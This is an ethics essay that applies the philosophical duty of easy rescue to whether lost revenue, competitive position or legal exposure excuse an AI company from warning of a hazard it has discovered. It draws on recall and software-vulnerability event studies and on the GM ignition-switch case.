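# Which Costs Excuse an AI Company from Warning of a Hazard

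## Easy rescues and the limit on what they may cost

The duty of easy rescue is the moral duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. The stock example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone thinks the passer-by must pull the child out. Philosophers have used the duty in debates about famine relief, vaccination and medical research. It also applies to frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Such a company may learn of a hazard before anyone else. It can then warn people who can act on the information, whether they are those at risk, a government, other developers or the public. If the warning is an easy rescue, the company must give it. A company that stays silent will probably reply that warning would have cost too much, whether through lost revenue, lower returns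 for shareholders, a weaker competitive position or legal exposure.

Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion knows of a hazard that could seriously harm people outside the company, and a warning would lower its value by $2.5 billion. That is 0.5% of the company's value, but more money than almost anyone will ever own. It is not obvious whether this cost is small or large, or whether it is the kind of cost that should be weighed against other people's safety.

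### The pond and the clause about cost

*The moral obligation to be vaccinated* says that most reasonable people accept the duty of easy rescue whatever moral theory they hold, with the possible exception of some libertarians. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* states the duty as a principle that X ought to do something when the cost to X is small and the benefit to Y is large. The same article contrasts rescue from a shallow pond with rescue from deep water with strong currents. People admire a swimmer who risks her life in the second case, but they would not necessarily fault someone who stayed on the bank.

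The pond example comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which argues that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief. Singer's strong principle requires anyone who can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" to do so. Such a sacrifice can mean causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. His moderate principle applies when one can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both principles require a rescue that only muddies the rescuer's clothes, and they give different answers only as the sacrifice grows. Singer thought the strong principle correct, and he accepted that it seems to oblige people to keep giving until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. He offered the moderate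 one to show that even a principle he considered undeniable would change how people in rich countries live.

T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from 1998, holds that it would be wrong not to prevent something very bad when one can do so by making "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice", as *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* words it. Singer's strong principle compares the rescuer's loss with the victim's, whereas Scanlon considers how large the rescuer's loss is in itself. For example, an arm matters less than a child's life, so the strong principle requires a rescuer to give up an arm to save a child. Scanlon's principle does not require this, because losing an arm is more than a moderate sacrifice. Scanlon also counts what someone has already given up in earlier rescues, which limits the total. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public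 health* combines the two approaches by requiring that the rescuer can reasonably bear the sacrifice and that the benefit is large relative to it.

Each of these principles has a cost condition, roughly "at not too high a cost", but none specifies which losses count when the rescuer is a company. Singer came close to admitting this gap in a later postscript, where he wrote that a full account of moral significance would take a complete ethical theory, so he had let readers supply their own version, within limits. This works with readers who agree that being fashionably dressed has no moral significance, but his critic John Arthur pointed out that people could disagree without being obviously irrational. Singer conceded the point and added that the moderate principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. A company could avoid it too, since a board that sincerely regards market share as morally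 significant would hardly ever have to warn anybody under the moderate principle. It would have less room under the strong principle, because it would have to claim that its market share matters about as much as the harm does.

The kind of loss seems to matter as well as the amount. In *How Much for the Child?* (2012), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that, with some exceptions, a person must bear only a moderate loss even to save a child dying right in front of them. In one of their cases, a man called Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, and he can save a child only by diverting a railway trolley into the car. In another, he can save a child only by diverting an avalanche into the new house that holds most of his savings. They think Bob must give up the car, but need not give up the house unless he can count on others to compensate him. Part of their explanation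 is that buying such a car was imprudent and raises everyone else's insurance premiums.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on Singer and assistance-based duties*, finds this unconvincing. Even if Bob had insured the car and paid everyone else for the extra premiums, his duty to sacrifice it would be just as strict. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the better explanation is that an interest in having a home ranks above an interest in a collector's car, however much the owner loves the car. If the Bugatti were a caravan and Bob had nowhere else to live, the two cases would match. This explanation seems more useful for a company, because anyone judging whether $2.5 billion is too much first has to say who loses what when the value falls. Sobel similarly argues that anyone who objects that a moral theory is too demanding has to explain which costs are especially demanding, and why morality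 should give priority to avoiding them.

### Why people may favour themselves

The usual reason for having a cost condition is that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, which philosophers call an agent-relative permission. The demandingness complaint, that a supposed duty asks too much of the one who bears it, normally relies on such a permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives an example. If either you or two strangers must die, you may save yourself. But a third person who can save either you or the two strangers must save the strangers, because your death is no special loss to that person. Similarly, if the AI developer has a permission to spare itself $2.5 billion, only the developer has it, and a government official who learned of the hazard could not use it as a reason for keeping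 quiet.

Philosophers have offered several grounds for the permission. Samuel Scheffler argues that people can rank outcomes impersonally, by the total good in them, but also care more about their own projects because those projects are theirs. He thinks an adequate morality should reflect both perspectives. Others argue that people have authority over their own bodies, time and resources. If you had to hand these over whenever someone else would gain slightly more from them, they would be no more yours than anyone else's. A related argument is that a duty always to do the most good would remove moral autonomy, the freedom to choose among a wide range of acts that morality allows. Some add that, under such a duty, a person counts only as a means to the greatest good. All of these arguments start from facts about human beings, and whether any of them applies to a company is a separate question.

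Garrett Cullity argues instead that a morality without such permissions contradicts itself. If it is wrong for you to spend $1,000 on your own pleasures, he reasons, it must also be wrong for the people you give it to if they spend it on theirs, and you surely cannot have a duty to help others do wrong. Richard Arneson replies that the recipients are worse off and so gain more from the money. On his view, giving it away does more good even if they spend it on pleasures, so there is no contradiction.

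The other grounds also have critics. Shelly Kagan asks whether they support the permission or only restate it in grander words. Singer denies that one's interests deserve extra weight simply for being one's own, because he thinks a moral judgment must be impartial to some degree. He grants that things may go better when people look after their own lives first, but he treats this as a secondary rule, which an evil as extreme as starvation overrides.

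Lippert-Rasmussen criticises the appeal to autonomy, which Barry and Øverland try to balance against the equal worth of persons. In one ordinary sense, people are autonomous when they act on motives that fit their own outlook, and strict duties to help do not reduce that. Barry and Øverland need a special sense, in which people have more autonomy the more they are morally permitted to favour themselves. It is hard to believe that anyone has an interest in having as much of that as possible. A defender could say that people need only enough of it, but this replaces the balance with a threshold, and someone then has to say where the threshold lies.

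These objections do not show that people lack the permission. Few believe that you must die to save two strangers, and some philosophers are surer that you need not than they are of any theory explaining why. But that intuition is about a human life, so it gives much less support to a company claiming the same permission. The company would therefore have to rely more on the contested grounds.

### Difficulty, and what a high cost does to a duty

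An act's cost is different from its difficulty. McElwee, in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that an act's psychological difficulty can make a duty demanding in a way that its cost in welfare does not capture. Lippert-Rasmussen illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who has taken a relaxing drug may find it easy to write a cheque for all her savings, though doing so is very costly. Someone who enjoys persuading large companies to give to charity may find the work hard, though it costs him nothing.

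In another example, Ann can save a child only by jumping into a pond where a crocodile will bite off her arm. Surgeons will then fit an equally good one, and she will be compensated for the pain and pay only a small fee. Many people would still doubt that she has to jump, which can hardly be because of the cost. A second case removes the difficulty of jumping but keeps a cost. Suppose you didn't jump, and a sorcerer offers to change the past so that you did, lost your arm and received the new one. You would remember none of the pain, but you would face a more than moderate hospital bill. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks you should accept the offer.

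Warnings can differ in the same way. A warning may be hard to give but cost almost nothing, as when a safety team has to persuade reluctant executives to admit a mistake. Another may be easy to give but very expensive, as when one employee posts a notice in an afternoon and the company loses $2.5 billion by the next morning. The executives' discomfort may explain their hesitation, and perhaps make them less blameworthy, but it isn't part of what a warning costs.

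When the cost of warning is too high, people ordinarily say it "excuses" the company, but the word covers three quite different results.

In *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, Collins treats acceptable cost as one of the conditions for having a duty to assist, so the duty never arises if the act is too costly. The test adds together the expected gains and losses of the rescuer and of the person in need, so a heavy loss to the rescuer rules out the duty only if it is out of proportion to the benefits. On this view, if a cost of $2.5 billion was out of proportion to the benefits of warning, the company had no duty to warn and has nothing to answer for.

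The cost may instead outweigh the duty. On the views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers at most length, the duty to help is real and has a certain strength, but the agent's own interests sometimes outweigh it. An outweighed duty plausibly still has some force, so a company excused from publishing a warning would still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as telling a government in private. These views differ on how the agent's interests count. Some treat them as a reason that can make helping wrong when it would cost the agent too much. Others treat them only as a permission not to help, so the company may always warn, whatever it stands to lose. The permissive version fits ordinary opinion better, since most people regard great sacrifices for others as heroic rather than wrong. A company that claims it *had to* stay silent therefore needs some argument beyond the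 cost to itself.

Lastly, the cost may excuse a failure to act without removing the duty. In the original version of Ann's case, the pain and the surgeons' fee together exceed a moderate cost, and Lippert-Rasmussen is inclined to say that she has a duty to jump but can be excused if she does not. An excused company still acted wrongly, even if nobody should blame it much. It should warn as soon as it can bring itself to, and outsiders still have a case for making it do so. Companies that point to lost revenue presumably mean that they did nothing wrong, which is a stronger claim than that they should be excused and needs a stronger argument.

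### Why a warning looks like an easy rescue

*Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* recounts Jeremy Bentham's three examples of bystanders with a clear duty to help. A woman's head-dress catches fire with water close by, a drunken man lies face down in a puddle, and a man carrying a lighted candle walks towards a room where gunpowder lies scattered. In the last case, a bystander who knows about the gunpowder needs to say only a few words. An AI company that knows of a hazard is in much the same position, because it can pass on what it knows with a telephone call or a short report.

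The company may also be the only party that knows about the hazard. Collins holds that whoever can help at no greater cost than anyone else has a stronger duty than someone who is merely able to help. If several developers know and all keep quiet, Singer's argument still applies, since he holds that a person is no less obliged to wade into the pond because others around it are doing nothing.

In other respects the warning resembles famine relief more than the pond. The people at risk are mostly far away, and nobody can yet name them. Some philosophers think such differences weaken the duty, while Singer and others disagree. The duty to warn also recurs, because a developer that keeps testing its models will keep finding hazards. Collins agrees that repeated sacrifices add up. It may be fair to demand that someone spend a day saving one life, even if it is unfair to demand 20,000 such days.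 But someone who can manage to rescue only ten children out of a hundred must still rescue those ten. By the same reasoning, a company must still give its first warning even if a hundredth would ruin it.

A company can deny that a warning is an easy rescue by claiming either that it would not be easy or that it would not be a rescue. Both denials appear in the full title of the neuroimaging article, which ends "Never Easy, Rarely Rescue". The article rejects the duty of easy rescue as a guide to handling incidental findings, the abnormalities that researchers come across in brain scans while looking for something else. A company might likewise say that its warning would rescue nobody because the recipients could do nothing useful with it. Sometimes that will be true, but uncertainty about whether the warning would help is not enough to show it. On Collins's account, the chance of success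 needed for a duty to rescue falls as the stakes rise. For example, someone who could fire a rocket at an asteroid about to kill everyone may have a duty to fire it even if it will probably miss.

A company can also deny that warning is easy, because sending the message costs little but the consequences may cost a great deal. Most of the dispute is about this point. Even if the company is right, it has not yet shown that it may keep quiet. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* observes that most people would accept a duty to stop for someone whose life is in danger even if it meant missing a flight, which is already more than an easy rescue. A developer that created the hazard is also more than a bystander, and it may have a duty not to harm people. Many philosophers hold that costs to oneself count for less against that duty than against a duty to rescue, or don't count at all.

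Someone judging a real case would work through these questions in order:

1. Which warning was open to the company, and what would it have cost on balance, after subtracting what the company would gain by warning and what silence would have cost it anyway?
2. Can a duty ask too much of a company at all, as it can of a person?
3. Do lost revenue and lower shareholder returns count as costs of the right kind? Does a weaker competitive position? Does legal exposure?
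4. How large must a cost that does count be before the company may stay silent?
5. What do the answers imply for the warnings that AI companies gave, delayed or withheld in 2026?

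## Choosing the warning and measuring what it costs

A company can usually warn of a hazard in more than one way. It can write privately to the people at risk, report to a government in confidence, tell the firms able to fix the problem and publish once they have fixed it, or make a public statement immediately. The costs differ enormously. A confidential report may take a few days of staff time, whereas a public statement may send customers to a rival within the week. So a company that says warning was too expensive has to show that it could not afford even the cheapest warning that would have worked. Showing that a press conference would have cost too much is not enough if a private letter would have worked.

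In *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, Collins applies the cost test slightly differently, to the rescuer's "most efficacious measure", meaning the one most likely to succeed. This could excuse too much. Suppose a public statement has a 95% chance of protecting the people at risk and costs $2.5 billion, while a confidential report has a 90% chance and costs $10 million. If $2.5 billion is too much, then on a literal reading the company need not warn at all, even though the report is nearly as likely to work and costs 0.4% as much. It seems better to start with the cheapest warning whose chance of success is proportionate to the harm, and to pay for a more expensive one only if that fails.

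### Four ways to warn

Private notice works when the company knows who is at risk and those people can protect themselves. If a flaw affects only forty business customers, calling each of them may be enough. Private notice doesn't work when the hazard threatens strangers, such as people a criminal might use the company's model to defraud, because the company has no list of them.

A confidential report to a government suits a hazard that only a state can deal with, or one whose details would be dangerous to publish. The company has to give officials enough detail to act on, and the officials need the legal power and staff to do so. If they ignore the report, it protects nobody, and the company has to try another way to give the warning.

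In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, agrees on a publication date, and publishes after the maker has had time to produce a fix. An AI developer that finds a weakness in its own model could do the same with other developers whose models probably share it. Without an agreed date, those developers could put off the fix indefinitely.

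A public statement usually costs the company more than any other warning, but it may be the only one that works when nobody can identify everyone at risk or when less public warnings have failed. The company can still say that the hazard exists and how to avoid it without explaining how to exploit it.

### Harm that the warning itself may do

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a product with a security flaw. If nobody says anything, attackers who find the flaw themselves will break into ten. A public notice leads 900 hospitals to install a fix within days, but every attacker also learns from it where to look, and they break into 20 of the 100 hospitals that are slow, twice as many as if nobody had said anything. If a private notice prompted the same 900 hospitals to install the fix, there would be about one break-in, because only 100 hospitals would still have the flaw and attackers would know no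 more than before.

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, start from the premise that hackers mostly exploit flaws after they are announced rather than discovering them. Where that is true, it matters a great deal who hears of a flaw first. It is probably less true of attackers who can use an AI system to search for flaws, and silence protects customers less against them. Customers can also lose heavily from a flaw in someone else's product. Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, linked software vulnerabilities to the firms that use the software. They found that exposed firms were more likely to suffer cyberattacks and that their investment and sales growth fell. A customer who hears of the flaw in time may avoid some of this harm.

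Collins counts harm that a rescue does to the person rescued as a cost of the rescue. If a clumsy swimmer saves a toddler but gives him a concussion, and the toddler would otherwise have come out unhurt, the concussion is added to the same total as the swimmer's ruined shoes. The extra break-ins at the slow hospitals are a cost of this kind, since the notice was supposed to protect those hospitals.

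Attackers may also use what they learn against people whom the original hazard never threatened. Collins excludes harm to these outsiders from the cost condition, so it cannot make a warning "too costly" in this sense. Collins argues that people who think morality is about producing the best total outcome will treat the duty to assist as a rule of thumb, which would be useless if it required adding up effects on the whole world. Those who think in terms of rights will instead say that the duty is owed to the person in need, who alone is wronged if nobody helps.

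It can still matter, because the duty holds only in the absence of what Collins calls defeaters, and a duty not to help criminals harm strangers looks like one. But the two routes lead to different conclusions about what the company should do. If publishing the details would endanger outsiders, the company shouldn't publish them, but it can still telephone a government agency. A company worried about attackers therefore has a good reason to warn privately and, in most cases, no reason to stay silent.

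### Whether somebody else should warn instead

Someone else may be able to give the warning at less sacrifice. Collins imagines two people beside the pond, one in expensive high heels and the other in cheap gumboots. If the person in heels jumps in when the other would have, she displaces a better rescue. This "ideal-relative sacrifice" is Collins's reason for giving the stronger duty to the helper who would sacrifice least, though the person in heels keeps a weaker one. An independent researcher who has found the same flaw as an AI company but has no customers to lose is like the person in gumboots.

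This helps the company only if the researcher will speak. In another of Collins's cases, Ash has broken his leg and his housemate Brandy is the obvious person to take him to hospital, but she is watching television and can't be persuaded to go. Their neighbour Cara knows this. Cara then has a strong duty to take him, and Brandy still has hers, because people cannot escape a duty by not wanting to do it. The rule is to be realistic about what others will do and to assume that you will do your own duty. If two developers know of a hazard and each expects the other to keep quiet, both have a strong duty to report it.

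### Four rules for counting the cost

Once the company has chosen a warning, it has to compare what happens if it warns with what would have happened if it had stayed silent. Collins treats the cost of a rescue as an opportunity cost, the difference between how the rescuer fares if she helps and how she would have fared if she had not. Her position beforehand is irrelevant. Suppose a company's shares fall by 3% in the week after a warning, while shares in similar companies fall by 2% for unrelated reasons. The warning has cost the company about 1% of its share price. Likewise, if the warning drives away a customer who was going to leave a month later anyway, the company loses one month's business.

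The cost of an action is its losses minus its gains. If the toddler's grateful parents give the rescuer money, this can make up for her muddy shoes. A warning may bring in customers who value candour, or prevent accidents that the company would have had to pay for. Car recalls provide some evidence of the second kind of gain. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, analysed 459 yearly observations of 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because reliability changed. A car maker that counts what it spent on a recall but ignores the accidents the recall prevented will overstate the cost.

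Collins also weights each possible gain and loss by its likelihood, because a duty has to guide people before they know how things will turn out. If a warning is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $4 billion, its expected cost is $2.5 billion. The likelihoods must be ones the agent reasonably believes or could reasonably believe. If a board's own security staff put the chance of a leak at 60%, the board cannot use 5% because it prefers the answer. If the board stays silent and escapes harm by luck, that does not show that silence had the lower expected cost when the board chose it.

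Finally, the agent's own valuation does not decide what counts as a loss. Collins wants a measure of value that we can share, because what we owe each other must be intelligible to both of us. The idea draws heavily on Carbonell's *The Ratcheting-Up Effect* (2012), which points out that nobody can justify refusing to save a life in order to keep a milkshake or a collection of toy soldiers, however much he loves them. But Carbonell allows for unusual attachments that others can understand. The autistic man in the film *Rain Man* becomes so distressed when he misses certain television programmes that he might hurt himself. Most people do not need television in that way, but everyone understands the need to feel safe.

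Both philosophers take another argument for a shared measure from Stephen Darwall. If realising whatever you value automatically benefited you, nobody could sacrifice anything for a cause except through weakness of will. A founder who cared deeply about public safety would lose nothing by ruining the company for it, which is absurd.

This rule closes the gap in Singer's moderate principle. Even if a board sincerely values its market share, it still has to explain to the people at risk, in terms they could recognise, why losing it would be bad and for whom.

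### Carbonell's objection to netting

Carbonell disagrees with subtracting gains from losses. Her example is a gifted young gymnast who gives up playing with friends, sleeping late at weekends and going to an ordinary school. In return she gets physical fitness, the thrill of winning and a university scholarship. Even if we could put all of this on one scale and the gains came out larger, it would still be odd to say that she had sacrificed nothing, because the scholarship does not replace the childhood experiences she gave up.

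This point depends on the difference between comparing a gain with a loss and making up for the loss. Carbonell grants that a life in which gains balance the losses is better than one with only the losses. But she uses "compensate" to mean that the gain replaces what was lost and leaves nothing missing, and gains in one part of life seldom do this for losses in another. She therefore counts losses without subtracting gains, so an unreasonable sacrifice can limit a duty even if it makes something better possible.

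Collins replies that some gains do replace losses completely, as the parents' money can replace the shoes, and it would be strange to ignore them when asking whether the rescuer sacrificed too much. Collins adds that when the gain and the loss really are of different kinds, neither erases the other, so it is unclear why the loss alone should cancel the duty. Collins concedes that a few losses, perhaps of one's basic civil rights or close family, are so bad that they leave the agent worse off overall, whatever the agent gains.

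Collins seems to be right about a company's finances. A billion dollars from new customers fully makes up for a billion lost from old ones, even in Carbonell's strict sense of the word. Her objection is stronger for the people who work there. A warning might lead to fifty salespeople losing their jobs but also win the company a government contract that brings its net cost to zero. The contract does nothing for the salespeople. Collins's rule nets gains and losses within one agent, so the answer depends on whether that agent is the company or the people who make it up.

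### The figures for the example company

Take again the AI developer worth $500 billion. It cannot identify the people at risk, and no government could reach them in time, so only a public statement would work. The statement would lower the company's value by $2.5 billion:

| What the company loses by warning | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales to buyers who would do without the product | $0.5 billion |
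| Sales to rivals | $1.0 billion |
| Compensation for harm already done | $0.8 billion |
| Groundless claims | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $2.5 billion |

The company owes the $0.8 billion to people it has already hurt, and silence saves it this money only because they don't know whom to sue. Under the opportunity-cost rule, the money still counts as a cost of warning, since the company would have kept it by saying nothing. That doesn't settle whether the company may use the loss to excuse not warning.

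Staying silent may also cost the company money. The hazard could still come out through an accident, a journalist or a former employee, and the company would then lose $6 billion in all. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the company's net cost of warning is $2.5 billion minus *p* times $6 billion.

| Chance that the hazard emerges anyway | Expected cost of silence | Net cost of warning |
|---|---|---|
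| 0% | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| about 42% | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| 60% | $3.6 billion | a saving of $1.1 billion |
| 80% | $4.8 billion | a saving of $2.3 billion |

At 60%, warning leaves the company $1.1 billion better off. The break-even chance is 2.5 divided by 6, or about 42%. Above that, the company cannot object to the cost, because its financial interest alone is reason enough to warn.

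If the directors estimate the chance at 30% instead of 60%, the saving of $1.1 billion becomes a cost of $0.7 billion, so directors who would rather stay silent have a motive to guess low. An outsider can partly check their estimate by finding out how many employees know of the hazard, whether independent researchers could run the same tests, and how often similar hazards have come to light.

These sums cover only the company's side of Collins's test, not the gains and losses of the people at risk, and they include the cost of only one warning.

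### What share prices show about recalls and software flaws

Companies seldom publish what a warning cost them. In a study of US meat and poultry recalls, Pozo and Schroeder (2015) note that outsiders generally cannot get the company data needed to measure a firm's losses directly. Researchers therefore use share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a share normally moves with the market and attribute any unusual movement around an announcement to the news. For example, if the market falls by 1% on the day of a recall, and a share that usually tracks it falls by 1.5%, researchers attribute the extra 0.5 percentage points to the recall.

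Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, used this method on drug recalls and on 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times what the recalls directly cost. If that is typical, a company that budgets only for repairs and postage will badly underestimate what a warning costs.

It may not be typical. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. In other estimates, share prices rebounded about a week after a car recall, reversing most of the fall. When a price recovers fully, only shareholders who sold before the recovery lose money. The lasting losses occurred mainly in 1977 and 1978, when regulators enforced the rules vigorously, and at Chrysler, which was then vulnerable.

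Newer work on cars also finds small effects. Astvansh and Eshghi (2022) report an average fall of 0.22%, equivalent to $81 million, with larger falls after longer regulatory investigations and smaller ones for older products. In a student essay on 1,165 recalls by ten car makers between 2000 and 2021, Guo finds that the average fall in prices over the seven days around the announcement was too small to rule out chance.

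Food recalls seem to hurt shareholders more when people could fall ill. From 1994 to 2013, US regulators recorded almost 1,300 meat and poultry recalls, nearly three quarters of them in the most serious class. *Meat and Poultry Recalls* (Pork Business) puts the average fall in share price at 1.15% when the recall involved a health hazard. Larger recalls cost shareholders more. *Study Five Major Factors Impact Economic Costs of Meat Poultry Recalls* (Food Safety News, 2015) reports that share prices took four or five days on average to reflect a recall, but could react within a day if the hazard was major.

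Software is a closer comparison to AI. Telang and Wattal collected reports of vulnerabilities from newspapers and from CERT, an organisation that handles security flaws, and found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its share value on average when someone reported a flaw in its product. The loss was greater if the flaw was severe or the vendor had no fix ready. This is another reason to favour coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix.

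For a company worth $500 billion, the figure for cars would mean a loss of $1.1 billion, the one for software $3.0 billion and the one for hazardous meat $5.75 billion. So $2.5 billion is a plausible cost for a warning, though there is no particular reason to expect a percentage from chicken processors to fit an AI developer. A warning that badly damaged the company's reputation could cost much more. Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, which would be $41.5 billion here. In his model, a recall lowers the product's price and the firm's value, and both then climb steadily until the next defect.

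### Whether it pays to speak first

The evidence mostly suggests that investors react worse when a company acts early than when it waits. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2008), in *Does a Firm’s Product Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, compared the two approaches using US consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007. Share prices fell more when the company had acted early, perhaps because investors took its haste as a sign that the problem was serious. Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied product-harm crises at listed Chinese firms from 2015 to 2021 and also found that investors responded better to a passive response when the news first came out.

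Telang and Wattal found that a software vendor lost no more when a third party announced the flaw than when it did so itself. Under the opportunity-cost rule, this suggests that warning has a low net cost when exposure is likely, because the company will probably lose the money anyway. The finding can also be read as showing that vendors have no incentive to disclose. If exposure by someone else cost the example company the same $2.5 billion as warning, rather than $6 billion, then at a 60% chance of exposure, silence would have an expected cost of $1.5 billion and warning would cost a net $1.0 billion. That net cost approaches zero as exposure becomes certain, but warning saves money only if exposure costs more than warning, as it does in the original example.

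None of these studies measures the net cost of a warning. An event study shows how much value a company lost when investors learned of a problem. It cannot show how much the company would have lost if investors had learned of the problem later from somebody else, so it measures something closer to the gross $2.5 billion than to the net figure. It also doesn't divide the loss into sales that went to rivals, sales that nobody made and compensation for victims.

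The samples also leave out hazards that companies kept secret. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), reviewing the research on recalls, describe a voluntary recall as managers' voluntary disclosure of bad news and say that its causes remain under-researched. If companies tend to come forward when they expect small losses, the recorded losses will understate what the silent companies would have lost by disclosing. If they come forward only when the hazard is about to become public anyway, the recorded losses may overstate the losses caused by the announcement itself.

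Share prices can also leave out harm. Ted Schroeder, one of the researchers on meat recalls, told Food Safety News that share prices do not reflect public costs such as illness. Ottonello and Rizzo found that investors were slow to react to vulnerability announcements, probably because they overlooked the links between software companies and their customers. Measuring the price change over only two or three days would then understate the loss. Also, a developer whose shares do not trade has no daily price to measure.

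### What silence cost General Motors

General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. People at the company had known of trouble with the switch for about a decade when General Motors began recalling the cars in February 2014. It recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault. In a 2015 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that it had failed to tell its safety regulator about the defect from spring 2012 until the recall.

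The company paid $900 million under that settlement, another $35 million to the regulator, and $300 million to shareholders who had sued. A compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the switch and paid out about $595 million. The total was roughly $1.8 billion, not including the cost of repairing cars.

But only part of this was the cost of silence. If General Motors had warned drivers in the spring of 2012, it would still have had to repair the cars and compensate people whom the switch had already injured. The penalties and the shareholders' settlement, about $1.2 billion, more plausibly resulted from keeping quiet, as did whatever the fund paid for crashes that an earlier recall would have prevented. Silence also let the company put off the expense of the recall for nearly two years and keep selling cars to people who knew nothing of the fault. Nobody can say exactly what it would have lost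 by speaking in 2012, but it is hard to believe that speaking would have added $1.2 billion to its costs.

Merck faced a similar claim about its painkiller Vioxx. Shareholders alleged that the company had made misleading statements about the drug's risks to the heart, and the case settled for $1.062 billion in 2016 after more than a decade, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents shareholders in such suits. Although the settlement does not prove the allegation, it shows how much a credible charge of hiding a hazard can cost a company.

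Cases like these support the assumption that exposure may cost a company more than warning would have. They don't show how likely exposure is, because a hazard that stays hidden leaves no lawsuit or recall to study. An AI company may have found its hazard in a test that only a few employees saw, on a model that no outsider can examine. Suppose the example company's hazard would never become known if the company kept quiet. Silence would then cost it nothing, the net cost of warning would be the full $2.5 billion, and no one could argue that honesty was in the company's own interest. Any obligation to warn would have to rest on what the company owed other people.

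## Whether a company can be asked too much

A company that would lose the full $2.5 billion by warning might make a demandingness complaint, as a person could. But the complaint normally relies on an agent-relative permission, and it is not obvious that a company has one. Collins concludes in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020) that states, businesses and charities cannot make the complaint in their own right, as opposed to passing on complaints from the people in them.

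Whether a company may give extra weight to its own losses can determine whether it must warn. Suppose a warning would cost the company $2.5 billion and prevent $5 billion in harm. If the company may count its own losses three times over, it can treat its loss as $7.5 billion and stay silent. Without that permission, its loss counts as $2.5 billion at most, and it has to warn.

### How a company differs from its members

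A company can have a complaint of its own only if it is more than a collection of employees and shareholders, and Collins assumes that it is. On this view, a group is an agent when its members commit, at least provisionally, to a joint way of making decisions that keeps new decisions reasonably consistent with old ones. This can include votes, committees, orders and informal bargaining. The group may end up with a preference that no member shares. For example, if each curator at a gallery wants to show a different kind of older art, they may compromise on contemporary art. Calling this the gallery's preference means only that it guides what the gallery does, not that the gallery feels anything.

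Such a group can have moral duties if it can take moral reasons into account when making decisions. Collins offers three examples in which those duties seem to have limits. Peter Singer denies that art galleries must give some of their proceeds to the poor, because people set up the galleries for a different purpose. A small family-owned petrol station with thin margins might go out of business if it had to switch to sustainable energy. A state that gave the vote to foreigners affected by its laws might weaken its citizens' sense of community. It is natural to call each of these duties too demanding.

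### Why the burdens on members don't settle the question

Collins argues that a duty can be too demanding for a group even if carrying it out would not be too demanding for any member, and that it can be too demanding for a member without being too demanding for the group.

An organisation whose only goal is justice might run campaigns that take up its staff's evenings and weekends. This may be far more than anyone can fairly ask of the staff, but the organisation itself loses nothing, because every lost weekend advances its only goal. The staff's exhaustion may still be a good reason for the organisation to do less, but the reason would be harm to other people. Similarly, you may have to break a promise to a friend because keeping it would make someone else suffer terribly, even if keeping it would be no trouble to you.

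One objection is that the staff make up the organisation, so their exhaustion is a loss to it. Collins replies, following the philosopher Carol Rovane, that someone who works for a group leads a partly divided life. She works late as an employee but loses her evening as a private person, and the private person is outside the organisation. This seems a little strained, since the same woman agrees to work late on Friday and is tired on Saturday. Collins admits that a similar division might undermine individuals' complaints too, because it would make the costs someone bears as a consumer irrelevant to what she gives to charity. Collins answers that the parts of a private life are more closely connected to each other than to a job, but grants that the issue needs more discussion. Even if the division fails, the complaint still comes from a human being who has lost her evenings.

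Suppose every Swede stopped caring whether foreigners could vote in Sweden and accepted all the costs of letting them vote. Sweden could still have a long-standing goal of preserving its sense of community, which the change would frustrate. If a state can ever complain that a duty is too demanding, Sweden could complain here, although no Swede could. A company could be in the same position if a warning frustrated its plan to lead the market but every employee was glad to drop the plan. The question is therefore whether a group's own goals deserve protection.

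### Three arguments that protect people's deepest commitments

Collins considers only long-held goals that support many of a group's other goals and that the group treats as among its most important. The goals must also be morally acceptable, demandingness aside, so a racist organisation cannot object that a duty would frustrate its racism. Philosophers have defended people's commitments of this kind in at least three ways, and Collins argues that none of these works for groups.

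Cullity's argument that morality would otherwise contradict itself relies on what people owe each other. If you should help a stranger find a long-lost friend, it must be permissible for the stranger to pursue that friendship and for you to pursue your own. Collins answers that we don't ordinarily think companies must help each other achieve their deepest goals, or that individuals must help companies do so. The law sometimes requires technology companies to share code, but for the public's benefit. A company may have to give parental leave, but it gains no similar permission for itself, because it cannot raise children.

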